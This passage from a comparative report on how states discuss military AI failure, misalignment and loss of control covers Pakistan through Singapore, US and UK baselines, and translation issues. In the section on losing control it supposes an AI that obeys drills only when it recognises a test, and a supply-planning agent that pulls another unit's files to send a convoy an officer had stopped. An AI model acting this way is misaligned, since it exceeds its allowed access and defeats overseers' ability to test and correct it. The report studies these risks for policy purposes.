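|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | "Malfunction" of early-warning systems | "System malfunctions"; "target misidentification" | "Malfunctions" due to design flaws and bias | "Errors or inaccuracies" |
| Hostile interference | "Data poisoning"; cyberattacks | "Cybervulnerabilities" | "Data poisoning and spoofing" | "Exploitation of AI by malicious actors" |
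| Automation bias | Named | Not mentioned | Named | Not mentioned |
| Misalignment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Outputs that deviate from intended objectives" | "Emergent AI behaviour" |
| Loss of control | Difficulty in limiting the "magnitude and duration of conflicts" | Only a call for human control | Only a "lack of appropriate human judgment" | Not mentioned |

### Pakistan: losing control of a war

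Pakistan is mainly worried about escalation. It argues that deterrence depends on human rationality and political judgment, and that AI in nuclear command could remove both from a crisis. It sees a similar danger in conventional weapons that use AI when nuclear-armed countries are at war. Conventional and nuclear forces may share radars, missiles and command posts, so a strike on a headquarters that software has labelled conventional could look like the start of an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

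Speed makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side's software recommends a reply 50% larger than the attack it has just detected, and that commanders approve each reply within two minutes. A single missile leads, 20 minutes later, to a tenth reply of about 58 missiles, even though every program has worked as designed and a person has approved every salvo. If the software recommended replies 20% smaller than the attack, the exchange would die out just as quickly. Speed is therefore most dangerous when it leaves people no time to notice that the replies are growing.

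A 2022 incident supports Pakistan's case for keeping people involved. When a stray Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan, Pakistan did not retaliate, but a system set to fire back at every incoming missile would have.

Pakistan also warns that AI surveillance could give a government "a false sense of confidence" that it can destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Suppose an attacker's software has a 95% chance of locating each of 50 mobile launchers, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 50 is only about 8%, and on average it misses two or three. A leader who heard only the 95% figure might order a strike without realizing that some launchers would probably survive.

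Pakistan uses "control" in two senses. One is human control of weapons, and Pakistan wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without it. The other is control of the war, which is the concern behind its warning about the size and length of conflicts. Governments could lose that control even if every weapon obeyed its operator. The Russian researcher Kozyulin describes much the same danger as "strategic *tseitnot*".

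Pakistan also warns that poisoned data or a malfunction in an early-warning system could start a war. It says a system may lack robustness, passing its tests in one environment but not working reliably in another. It adds that commanders may trust the software so much that they overlook their own intuition and caution, then blame the software when something goes wrong. The Russian military lawyer Glukhov saw the same temptation for operators.

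Pakistan has an interest in these arguments. India has more money for the surveillance and precision weapons that a first strike would require, so restraints on them would limit India more. This interest does not make the arguments wrong, but it may help explain why Pakistan describes in detail what AI could do to stability in South Asia and does not mention testing its own systems.

The submission is also the only Pakistani text available on these points. Searches found no articles on them by Pakistani officers or academics, although the National Defence University in Islamabad and institutes close to the air force publish journals in English. Pakistani officers may be less worried than the country's diplomats, or worried about other things.

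### Indonesia and Iran: two objections to diplomatic language

Indonesia calls AI both "a force multiplier and a threat amplifier" and asks for a precautionary approach, which normally means acting against a serious danger before there is proof of harm. It wants legal reviews from procurement onwards, and it wants companies to monitor the risks in their products and tell others about them. This would help any country that buys a foreign drone with a built-in image classifier.

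Indonesia twice calls the risks of AI in nuclear command "existential". Here the word refers to the deliberate or accidental use of nuclear weapons, though it often refers to AI escaping human control.

Indonesia supports "meaningful human control", and its most useful argument is that governments still have to agree on what "meaningful" entails in practice. The phrase could require a person to set the area and hours of an attack before launch, to watch the weapon and cancel a strike if necessary, or to approve each target. A drone without a radio could meet only the first requirement. The last is formally met even if an officer approves each name after 20 seconds. Indonesia does not propose a threshold, so its own demand for meaningful human control is also undefined.

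Precaution may also conflict with another of Indonesia's aims, which is to avoid AI rules with conditions that restrict developing countries' access to the technology. A precautionary rule would probably impose some conditions, such as proof of testing before export, and a small armed force might find these hard to meet.

Iran considers the term "responsible application" too abstract for a field that needs exact terms, and wants "peaceful application" instead. It would also prefer a binding agreement to political declarations. Iran is partly right about the wording, because a government can call almost any use of AI responsible. But "peaceful" is not much more exact. Iran accepts that armed forces can use AI peacefully, and a government could describe a surveillance drone as peaceful even if it guided a missile the next day.

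Russia also dislikes the word "responsible", but it sees no need for new law and accepts that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI. Iran thinks it is too early to say that humanitarian law fully applies to AI. Until states agreed on the binding rules Iran wants, Iran's position would leave the protection of civilians less certain than Russia's would.

Iran's one-page text from March 2025 is about jurisdiction and vocabulary, so it cannot show whether Iranian officers worry about misidentification or jamming. It also predates Iran's two wars with Israel and the United States. Persian-language military journals would be better evidence.

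### South Korea: from code to training data

In 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and rounding made each count wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous operation, the error had grown to about a third of a second, long enough for the missile to travel more than 500 metres.

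Lee and colleagues (2018), software specialists at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, report that one recently completed guided-weapon system contained 8.5 million lines of code. Their Korean-language article is about reliability testing, which in South Korea means a systematic search for hidden defects in such code. The arms procurement agency, DAPA, sets the rules for this testing.

This kind of test suits software that people have written line by line, such as Russia's rule-based command systems. A classifier can mistake a tractor for a tank even if its code has no errors, because the fault can lie in what it learned from its training pictures.

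In *SW Reliability Test Verification in Performance Improvement Project* (Noh, Kim and colleagues, 2022), researchers at the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality explain that upgraded weapons reuse old software, which complicates the basis and rules for testing them. Retesting only the code that has changed could save time, but with AI it could miss serious problems, because engineers can retrain a classifier without changing any code.

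The same agency has since turned to data and performance. *A Study on AI-based Weapon System Data Quality Evaluation Indicators* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2023) examined systems that detect and track targets, including an intelligent guard system that the armed forces were trying out. It found that South Korea had begun to build an AI strategy and infrastructure for defence but that its management of data quality was still somewhat lacking. A year later, *Research on Ensuring Quality Assurance for the Introduction of AI-Enabled Weapon Systems* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) proposed evaluating performance over a weapon's whole life so that soldiers could use it with confidence. These technical articles by the agency's staff do not set policy, but they are direct evidence that people responsible for quality see gaps in it.

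Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*) and information security (*boan*), but *sinroeseong* means both reliability and trustworthiness. Searching for it will find articles about defects in code as well as articles about whether soldiers trust a machine. In its UN submission, written in English, South Korea names "reliability and trustworthiness" together and calls for safeguards that reduce "malfunctions or unintended consequences".

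Soldiers can distrust a system even when it is right. In February 2021, a North Korean man swam ashore near the South Korean town of Goseong. Military cameras recorded him repeatedly and alarms went off, but the guards did not respond, by the military's own account. Better training data might have made the guards more attentive by reducing earlier false alarms, but better detection that night would not have helped, because the equipment did detect him.

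In July 2025 the quality agency set up a working group to write standards for the safety and reliability of AI weapons (Financial News, *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched*, 2025). Development has gone ahead in the meantime. The defence ministry is building its own AI models from military data for use in command and in weapons, according to Kim Dong-won's Korean-language article for ZDNet Korea (2026). In October 2026 the ministry opened the first of five planned research centres, where robots will train for work such as mine clearance (Jhoo, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*, 2026).

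According to a November report by Kim Dong-won, ThinkforBL, a Korean company that verifies AI, argues that a high score on existing tests means little unless someone has also checked whether the test data resemble a battlefield. The company sells such checks, but its argument is sound. For example, a test range with too many targets inflates a classifier's score.

### An emergency stop outside the weapon

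Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's civilian AI Safety Institute, made a more demanding proposal at a defence seminar in Seoul in September 2026. According to Kim Dong-won's account of the seminar, Kim Myung-joo argued that people must be able to refuse the AI's judgment, reduce its authority or stop it. He said that giving them the final decision is not enough, because a commander with little time may simply accept what the screen shows.

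He wants designers to plan from the start for an emergency stop that works from outside the weapon. This is sensible, because faulty software then cannot block its own shutdown. But an external stop usually needs a radio signal, which North Korea could jam, as it has repeatedly jammed satellite navigation near the border. Engineers could instead make a weapon end its mission after, say, 60 seconds without a signal, but North Korea could then disable every such weapon by jamming the signal for a minute. If the weapon carries on without a signal, nobody can call it back while the signal is jammed. Designers have to choose between these failures for each weapon, and frequent stops are more acceptable in an unarmed scout than in an interceptor protecting a city.

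Kim Myung-joo also wants a record, like an aircraft's flight recorder, of what information the AI received and what it decided. Developers would note in advance which situations they had not properly tested. If they had noted that the AI was never tested in snow, a commander who used it in snow would find it harder to blame the machine.

### Singapore's four principles

Singapore attaches each of its principles to a particular risk:

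| Principle | Risk | What Singapore asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Emergent AI behaviour | Well-defined uses; developers and users who answer for outcomes |
| Reliable | Errors or inaccuracies | Testing to a level that suits the use; consistent output with little unintended bias |
| Robust | Exploitation by malicious actors | Design against cyber and adversarial threats; a well-documented development process |
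| Safe | Failure where safety is critical | Safety for the platform and for the "surrounding assets and personnel" |

Ng Eng Hen, then defence minister, called the principles "preliminary" in 2021, according to Milipol Asia-Pacific's *Military use of artificial intelligence has potential for destruction and disruption*. Three years later, at an international summit on military AI, he listed "the risks of AI failure" among the areas they cover (Ng, 2024, *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). This may have been easier because he was not being accused of any particular failure.

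Singapore defines "robust" more narrowly than engineers usually do. The term covers an enemy who deceives a camera but not fog that obscures its view, which falls under "reliable" if the intended use includes fog. "Safe" covers nearby equipment and personnel as well as the machine itself. It does not explicitly include civilians, although Singapore separately requires compliance with humanitarian law.

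"Emergent AI behaviour" is behaviour that nobody designed, and it may be harmless or a case of misalignment. Singapore's remedy is to define what the system is for and hold people accountable for the results. This limits where a misaligned system can do damage but may not reveal the misalignment. For example, a surveillance program that labels doubtful radar tracks "hostile" can be misaligned even though it has a well-defined use and an excellent score.

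South Korea's phrase "outputs that deviate from intended objectives" is closer to the definition of misalignment than the UN summary's reference to "design parameters". But South Korea attributes these outputs to design flaws and bias and gives no example, so the phrase could equally refer to ordinary errors.

Singaporean officials have become more direct about AI that acts on its own. In July 2026 Joseph Leong, the defence ministry's top civil servant, told defence officials that technology was moving from a tool to "an actor in its own right" (*Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong*, Leong, 2026). He described AI agents as "synthetic actors" that decide and act at machine speed. He warned that in military use they could access sensitive data and take highly consequential actions, including lethal ones, and that "if we lose control, we risk chaos".

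The last remark follows a passage on accountability, so Leong probably meant people who hand over too much to machines, though it could also describe a machine that no longer responds. He added that senior officials and commanders could not leave the problem to IT teams. A month earlier, the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, had insisted that people stay involved even where AI speeds up decisions, according to the Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026).

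In February 2026 a member of Singapore's parliament raised a cruder version of the problem, asking about safeguards against "rogue sentient" AI in defence and other critical areas. The government replied that there was no evidence that today's systems are sentient and that it had not studied "sentient AI" specifically (MDDI, 2026). An AI system does not have to be sentient to be misaligned, so the surveillance program could still mislabel an aircraft.

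### Who tests, and what follows a failure

Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) develops, buys and tests technology for the armed forces. It has been working with industry and universities on ways to verify and validate autonomous systems, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*. Verification normally means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what users need. If the specification mentioned only how fast the surveillance program resolves radar tracks, the program would pass verification but fail validation.

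DSTA and the air force can "independently design, test and deploy" software for drones using a kit from the American company Shield AI, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Singapore Airshow*. This gives Singapore much more insight into the software than a buyer would have into a finished classifier in a foreign drone. But "independently" here means without the supplier, not that an outsider checks DSTA's work, and DSTA has the same double role as India's DRDO.

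In January 2026, Singapore's DSTA and the Korean Register, an outside body that certifies ships, agreed to develop a framework for testing the software that unmanned boats use to perceive their surroundings, according to MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026). In South Korea, the Agency for Defense Development develops weapons and also employs specialists in software reliability, while the quality agency provides a separate check. Both agencies are government defence bodies, but Kim Myung-joo wants a third party independent of developers and users.

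Neither government's UN submission nor the Singaporean speeches give a pass mark or explain what happens to a system that falls short. In reply to a parliamentary question about Chinese drones, Chan said that the ministry assesses all equipment it buys for suitability and checks the cybersecurity of anything connected to military networks (Chan, 2025, *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question*). He did not explain how the ministry judges AI.

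The best example of this practice is an exercise in Australia in late 2025, where DSTA tried out more than 20 new applications of AI, robotics and other technology. Engineers worked beside soldiers, diagnosed faults and refined the prototypes "in rapid cycles", according to DSTA's *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield* (2025).

The same routine can mislead when militaries use it to decide whether a weapon enters service. Suppose an inadequate system has a one in ten chance of passing a trial by luck. If engineers make changes that do not help and run the trial up to five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Evaluators can guard against this by counting failed attempts and keeping a final set of test data that the engineers never see. They could also approve the system for a less dangerous job. Under Singapore's principle of testing to a level that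 suits the use, a classifier too inaccurate for strikes could still help with surveillance, provided nobody later connects it to a weapon.

### Do states with fewer systems write more freely?

A government with few AI weapons gives up little by demanding limits on them, and its warnings mostly embarrass other governments. One with many could damage its exports or reveal a weakness to an enemy by issuing the same warnings. Indonesia and Pakistan seem to fit this pattern. Iran may also fit, since it has thousands of attack drones and wrote nothing about failure, but many of those drones fly to fixed coordinates and have little to do with AI.

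South Korea and Singapore, the two heavy developers, do not fit this pattern. The five governments' UN papers can be compared reasonably fairly because they answered the same request by the same deadline. Counting generously, Pakistan and South Korea each mention four of the five kinds of trouble, Singapore three, Indonesia two and Iran none. Only South Korea's and Singapore's papers come close to describing misalignment. Outside the UN, South Korean engineers have published criticism of their country's methods, whereas Pakistan's and Indonesia's warnings are about military AI in general.

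Owning such systems may have more effect on which remedies a government will accept than on whether it mentions failure. Pakistan wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and Indonesia wants legal frameworks that cover all countries. South Korea prefers testing, training and monitoring. It considers binding rules premature and fears that "overly risk-centric" discussion could stifle innovation. These preferences suit a country with a growing arms industry, though engineers could hold them in good faith.

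Region also explains only some of the differences. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who attended all five regional consultations on military AI in 2024, found that most regions recognised many of the same risks but ranked them differently (Afina, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*). But Pakistan and Singapore are both in Asia, and Pakistan wrote mainly about nuclear escalation while Singapore wrote about design and testing.

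Recent use in war may affect how openly a country discusses AI risk more than the number of systems it has. Israel had a well-known targeting system and faced serious accusations, and it named no specific risk. South Korea and Singapore have no comparable record to defend, and both have helped to host summits on responsible military AI, where candour about risk is good for a country's reputation. Russia doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was at war and still wrote at length about testing and deactivation, though not about any failure of its own.

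These cases don't show how open South Korea or Singapore would be if one of their AI weapons killed civilians. South Korea published embarrassing findings about the alarms at Goseong, but nobody died there and no foreign government demanded an explanation.

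## Where failure, misalignment and loss of control appear, and where they do not

In the 13 countries covered so far, technical failure is the most widely discussed of the five kinds of trouble. Misalignment is the least discussed, and none of the texts describes it clearly.

In the table below, "remedy" means that a text names the problem and proposes a response. "Unclear" marks wording, such as a general call for human control, that could refer to something else. "Absent" means only that the texts discussed in a country's section do not mention the problem. The table excludes joint declarations, which many of these governments endorsed but did not draft alone.

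As a baseline, the last two rows cover the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

| Country | Technical failure | Hostile interference | Automation bias | Misalignment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Remedy: UN paper | Remedy: UN paper | Remedy: officer's article | Unclear: officers' articles | Remedy: UN paper |
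| Israel | Remedy: army explainer | Absent | Remedy: army explainer | Absent | Absent |
| India | Remedy: official framework | Remedy: official framework | Named: officers' paper | Unclear: officers' paper | Named: officers' paper |
| Turkey | Remedy: UN paper | Named: UN paper | Unclear: UN paper | Unclear: journal article | Unclear: UN paper |
| Azerbaijan | No text found | No text found | No text found | No text found | No text found |
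| UAE | Absent | Remedy: company interview | Absent | Absent | Remedy: company interview |
| Saudi Arabia | Remedy: civilian rules | Remedy: civilian rules | Remedy: civilian rules | Unclear: civilian rules | Remedy: civilian rules |
| Qatar | No text found | No text found | No text found | No text found | No text found |
| Pakistan | Named: UN paper | Named: UN paper | Named: UN paper | Absent | Remedy: UN paper |
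| Indonesia | Remedy: UN paper | Named: UN paper | Absent | Absent | Unclear: UN paper |
| Iran | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| South Korea | Remedy: UN paper, engineers' articles | Named: UN paper | Named: UN paper | Unclear: UN paper | Remedy: civilian official's talk |
| Singapore | Remedy: UN paper | Remedy: UN paper | Absent | Unclear: UN paper | Unclear: official's speech |
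| *United States* | Remedy: directive | Remedy: directive | Unclear: directive | Unclear: directive | Remedy: directive |
| *Britain* | Remedy: directive | Remedy: directive | Remedy: directive | Unclear: directive | Remedy: directive |

The type of text behind each row matters as much as the row's entries. Saudi Arabia's row is as full as Russia's, but all of it comes from civilian rules that were probably not written with weapons in mind. Iran's row is empty, but it is based on a single page of diplomatic prose.

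Officials and officers differ most on automation bias. Russia's diplomats left it out, while a Russian military lawyer proposed a law to protect operators who reject a machine's advice. The public summary of India's framework doesn't mention it either, but Indian officers do. One likely reason is that a laboratory can test a classifier by itself in an afternoon, whereas over-trust appears only after tired people have used the software for weeks. Israel's army is an exception, probably because its critics accuse it of over-trust.

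Loss of control is less well covered than it looks. Five of the 13 countries have a remedy in the loss-of-control column, but the Emirati one comes from a sales manager, the Saudi one from civilian rules and the South Korean one from the head of a civilian institute. Pakistan's remedy is a treaty ban that does not exist. Only Russia told the UN that weapons should have a way to be switched off, but it appears to have fielded a drone with no radio to receive a shutdown command.

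### The American and British baselines

The US Department of Defense's directive defines "failure" broadly, listing causes that include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The directive's main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

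Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach troops. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions off.

The definition of an unintended engagement depends on the result, not the cause. An interceptor that shot down an airliner would count whether it was misaligned or had a broken sensor. This makes sense for a safety rule, because the harm is the same either way. But it gives testers no particular reason to ask whether the developers trained the interceptor on the wrong objective.

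The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and other systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover the surveillance program that labels doubtful tracks "hostile" or a database like Israel's Lavender. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover much of the software that determines what an officer sees.

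In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. Two news searches turned up no report that the department has issued it, so the 2023 text is the latest available for comparison.

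The White House memorandum comes closer to addressing misalignment than the directive does. It requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines steerability as being able to shape how a system behaves internally so that it pursues the objectives it is given. A system that pursued other objectives would fail this test. But the surveillance program would pass, because it pursued the objective its developers gave it, which was to resolve tracks quickly. The definition does not cover cases where the given objective poorly describes what people wanted.

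Britain deals with that second problem without calling it misalignment. The UK MoD calls an AI system reliable if its behaviour "meets the intended outcomes", which is broader than meeting a written goal. It also wants developers to justify and document the performance measures they use to optimise a design. A reviewer who asked why the surveillance program's score depended on speed could find the fault before anyone used the program. The policy requires validation as well as verification, so a system must do more than meet its written specification.

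Of the two policies, the British one also covers automation bias more thoroughly. Training should help users "calibrate their trust" in a system under different conditions, including rare ones that strain the team of people and machines. Where AI advises an operator, developers should identify other sources of the same information, so that others can judge how much influence the AI has. For risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks.

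Neither document uses the word "misalignment". JSP 936 does use "alignment", but to mean older systems' compliance with the policy, so a keyword search would produce a false match. Both documents address misalignment indirectly, JSP 936 through dependability and the other through unintended engagements. The countries under study are therefore not far behind the baseline on misalignment, but they are much further behind on published procedures for approval, testing and retesting.

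Even that gap may be smaller than it looks, because the baseline documents are internal rules and most of the others are short papers for diplomats. India's ETAI framework would be a fairer comparison for JSP 936 if its criteria were public. It would also be fairer to compare Russia's or Pakistan's reply to the UN survey with Britain's.

Detailed rules do not guarantee what militaries do in practice, either. The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. When the UK MoD published its policy, it acknowledged that it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs, although the policy depends on competent people to carry it out.

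### Two meanings of losing control

"Loss of control" can mean that nobody can recall a weapon, such as when an attack drone loses its radio link or a munition has only four seconds left in its dive. It can also mean that a capable AI system resists correction, for example by working around an order to stop that it has received.

Armed forces can prepare for the first case with familiar methods, such as backup radios, time limits and drills. If a drone's link failed in 5% of recalls, the chance of 59 successful drills in a row would be only about 5%, so a run that long is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than 5%.

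Testers would learn much less from the same drills if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it recognises nine drills in ten and obeys every order in those, but ignores 5% of orders the rest of the time. It would pass 59 drills in a row about 74% of the time (0.995^59), yet in war it would ignore 5% of orders. Testers would need trials that the system cannot distinguish from real use, and they might not know whether they had succeeded.

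Most of the military texts clearly mean the first case or the looser idea that commanders hand over too much. Russia's call for "partial or complete deactivation" is about switching weapons off. The American directive's rule about time and area substitutes for recall when nobody can intervene. Pakistan worries mainly about control of a war, not of a single weapon.

A few texts come closer to the second meaning. The Russian engineer Burenok doubted that a commander could control a strong AI, which did not exist when he wrote. Kim Myung-joo's external emergency stop would help against a system that resists shutdown, although Kim was mainly concerned with commanders who accept what the screen shows. Singapore's Joseph Leong gave a warning about AI agents that could fit either meaning.

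An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives contains the clearest statement of the second meaning. It describes loss of control as including AI systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight" and that people cannot reliably contain. The proposal is evidence of its sponsors' concerns more than of the armed forces'. The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is broad enough to cover both meanings.

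Governments can also lose control to a supplier, which is the main fear in Turkish writing. The White House shares this fear, and its memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

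These kinds of control can conflict. A rule against remote shutdown by the supplier protects an army from blackmail in wartime, but it also prevents a developer who discovers misalignment after delivery from withdrawing the model until officials agree. The army then needs its own way to stop the system, and staff who know when to use it.

### Language models and agents

A system can resist correction without being conscious or hostile. Suppose a headquarters uses an AI agent to plan supply runs and scores it on deliveries completed by dawn. An officer who has heard about an ambush tries to stop one convoy by removing the agent's access to its schedule. The agent finds the schedule in another unit's files and sends the convoy anyway. The officer's correction has no effect, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

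A classifier that labels pictures cannot do this, because it takes no steps of its own. The second meaning therefore starts to matter in practice when armed forces give language models access to tools and networks, which they have begun to do. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to use AI agents for office work and AI decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". India's agreement with the company Sarvam includes software for agents, and South Korea's defence ministry is building its own models for use in command and in weapons.

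Military rules are only starting to address the risks of language models. In 2024 the UK MoD was worried that a language model's plausible mistakes might "mislead human operators into poor decision-making", which combines technical failure with automation bias. Its policy covers language models used in personnel work but exempts common office assistants where the risk is low. An assistant can lose that exemption if someone later connects it to a planning system.

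The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) goes further, requiring the defence secretary to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the services. They must assess how commanders could keep oversight of their missions and how people could override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". Their strategy should also preserve human decision-making, but only "to the extent practical".

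The law does not mention misalignment, but Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explicitly connects the two, arguing that misalignment could lead to loss of control in places such as armed forces. Apollo also points out that an enemy could cause misalignment on purpose by poisoning the training data. A force with a policy only for hostile interference would then still have to find the resulting misalignment. Apollo wants defence agencies to set acceptable failure rates in advance and test models for scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing a goal of its own. Apollo has a commercial and professional interest in such tests because it runs them, but setting the pass mark before seeing the results is good practice for any weapon.

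The vocabulary is still unsettled. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse "agentic warfare" with semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. An agent that drafts orders is not a weapon under Directive 3000.09, even when its drafts strongly influence who is killed.

### Testing the explanations

Secrecy is a better explanation for why militaries leave out figures than for why they leave out whole topics. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), yet it publishes the review procedure in full. A ministry could likewise name misalignment as a risk without revealing anything about its drones to an enemy.

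War experience draws attention to some failures more than others. After a strike, technicians can find a jammed receiver or a missing radio in the wreckage, but not a badly chosen training objective. This may be why fighting has produced so much writing about electronic warfare. War experience doesn't explain much about the differences between countries, though. Among those that have fought recently, Russia wrote at length about testing, Israel told the UN almost nothing about failure, and no relevant text turned up from Azerbaijan. South Korea and Singapore, which have fought no recent war, came closest to discussing misalignment in their UN papers.

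Fear of legal limits is a good explanation for what Russia and Israel leave out of diplomatic papers, but not for the absence of misalignment. Pakistan wants a binding treaty and Indonesia wants legal frameworks, so both would gain from describing a machine that pursues the wrong goal, but neither describes one. South Korea considers binding rules premature, yet it still named three kinds of trouble and came close to naming a fourth.

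Translation has a real but limited effect. The table gives the usual words, in Latin letters:

| Language | Reliability | Safety | Security | Directing a machine | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | *nadezhnost'* | *bezopasnost'* | *bezopasnost'* | *upravlenie* | *kontrol'* |
| Turkish | *güvenilirlik* | *güvenlik*, *emniyet* | *güvenlik* | *kontrol* | *denetim*, *kontrol* |
| Hebrew | *aminut* | *betihut* | *bitahon* | *shlita* | *bakara* |
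| Arabic | *mawthuqiyya* | *salama* | *amn* | *tahakkum*, *saytara* | *raqaba* |

Hebrew and Arabic have separate words for safety and security, while Russian and Turkish often use one word for both. This difference does not consistently predict how clearly a country's texts discuss accidents. Saudi Arabia's civilian rules fit the expectation that Israeli and Gulf texts would be clearer than Russian and Turkish ones, but Israel and the UAE do not. India, Pakistan and Singapore write in English, which also has separate words, but they leave misalignment out or describe it vaguely.

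Words with several meanings make this literature harder to search. Turkish *güvenilirlik*, Hebrew *aminut* and Arabic *mawthuqiyya* can each mean trustworthiness as well as reliability, so a search may return articles on whether soldiers trust a machine alongside articles on whether it works. "Control" is more difficult, because an English translator could write "human control" for either Hebrew *shlita*, which suggests command, or *bakara*, which suggests monitoring, and a person who monitors a weapon may have no means of stopping it. For alignment, Russian *vyravnivanie* and Turkish *hizalama* ordinarily refer to levelling or lining things up, so a search for either in a military journal could return articles on gun sights before any on AI.

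The explanation that best fits the pattern is an engineering tradition. Engineers usually define failure as a departure from requirements and test for it. Technical failure and hostile interference are therefore easy to include in a plan, with someone responsible and a result to report. A misaligned system may meet every written requirement, so the same plan does not cover it. This explanation fits Russia, India, South Korea and Singapore, but also the United States and Britain. However, the British rule about justifying performance measures is ordinary engineering too, so the tradition does not prevent anyone from finding misalignment.

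The kind of AI that armed forces had when they wrote probably matters too. Most of the texts are about drones and classifiers, in which misalignment is hard to tell from ordinary error. Governments answered the UN survey by April 2025, before the American law on overriding advanced AI (December 2025) and Leong's warning about agents (July 2026). If this explanation is right, misalignment should begin to appear in Indian and South Korean texts as those countries' forces adopt language models. If it is still absent after several years of use, habit or politics would be a better explanation.

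### What cross-country studies can show

Existing comparisons focus mostly on how states use or govern military AI, and only secondarily on how it fails. The 25 national studies by Borchert and colleagues follow a common outline with no separate heading for failure. They describe the situation in late 2023 and early 2024, before most plans for military AI agents were made. Puranen and Kukkola searched Russian periodicals systematically, but they looked for widely shared assumptions, and this approach obscures minority concerns.

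Afina had unusually direct access to governments through five regional consultations that the Netherlands and South Korea organised between February and June 2024. The Istanbul consultation covered the Middle East, the South Caucasus, south-east Europe and Central Asia. Officials were asked about their region's most important challenges in the responsible use of military AI. Their answers could reveal concerns that Azerbaijan or the Gulf states never publish, but the findings are reported by region, so a concern cannot be traced to the country that raised it.

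The method may also have made the regions look more alike. Before four of the five meetings, participants spent a day on a forecasting exercise with prepared scenarios, including the purchase of foreign surveillance software and decisions under time pressure. People who have just discussed the same scenarios are likely to raise some of the same risks. The exercise helped diplomacy by giving small delegations a common starting point, but it makes the regions' agreement weaker evidence of what each government thought beforehand.

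Grantland and colleagues' study, which UNIDIR commissioned from students at the University of Pennsylvania, covers six countries, but only Russia and India belong to the group this report covers. The researchers call their conclusions preliminary and rely heavily on news reports and official announcements. On France, they warn of over-reliance on AI decision support and of errors in contested environments. These warnings are their own assessment of French policy, and a careless reader could mistake them for concerns of the French armed forces. The same mistake is easy to make with any foreign scholar's account of Russia or Turkey.

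### Silence in public and neglect in private

The strongest objection to this comparison is that armed forces may study misalignment and loss of control in private. Relying on a single document can also be misleading. The US Defense Department's weapons directive does not name misalignment, but nearly three years later Congress ordered the department to study how people could override very advanced AI.

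More papers provide stronger evidence, though less than their number suggests. In the earlier example with invented figures, one paper that didn't mention misalignment raised confidence that a force was unworried about it from 50% to 58%. Five such papers would raise it to about 84% if each were an independent chance to mention the subject. But five papers from one ministry may all follow the same instructions, in which case they are little better as evidence than one.

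Some documents would be much better evidence because a force worried about these risks could hardly leave them out. A test plan for an AI agent has to list the behaviour that testers look for. A contract may require the supplier to demonstrate that operators can stop the system, and an accident report has to give a cause. Course materials from staff colleges would show what officers are taught, and interviews with test engineers could reveal concerns that are never published in journals. Armed forces could release parts of these documents without disclosing error rates or details of particular weapons.

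The United States will provide an early example if its steering committee delivers its report by the deadline of 31 January 2027. Congress requires the department to publish the unclassified part. None of the 13 governments is known to have set a similar deadline.

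## What these views have done to international rules

Governments discuss rules for military AI in four main venues, and none has produced a binding rule on autonomous weapons. The closest attempt failed in November 2026, when Russia and the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### Four venues and how each decides

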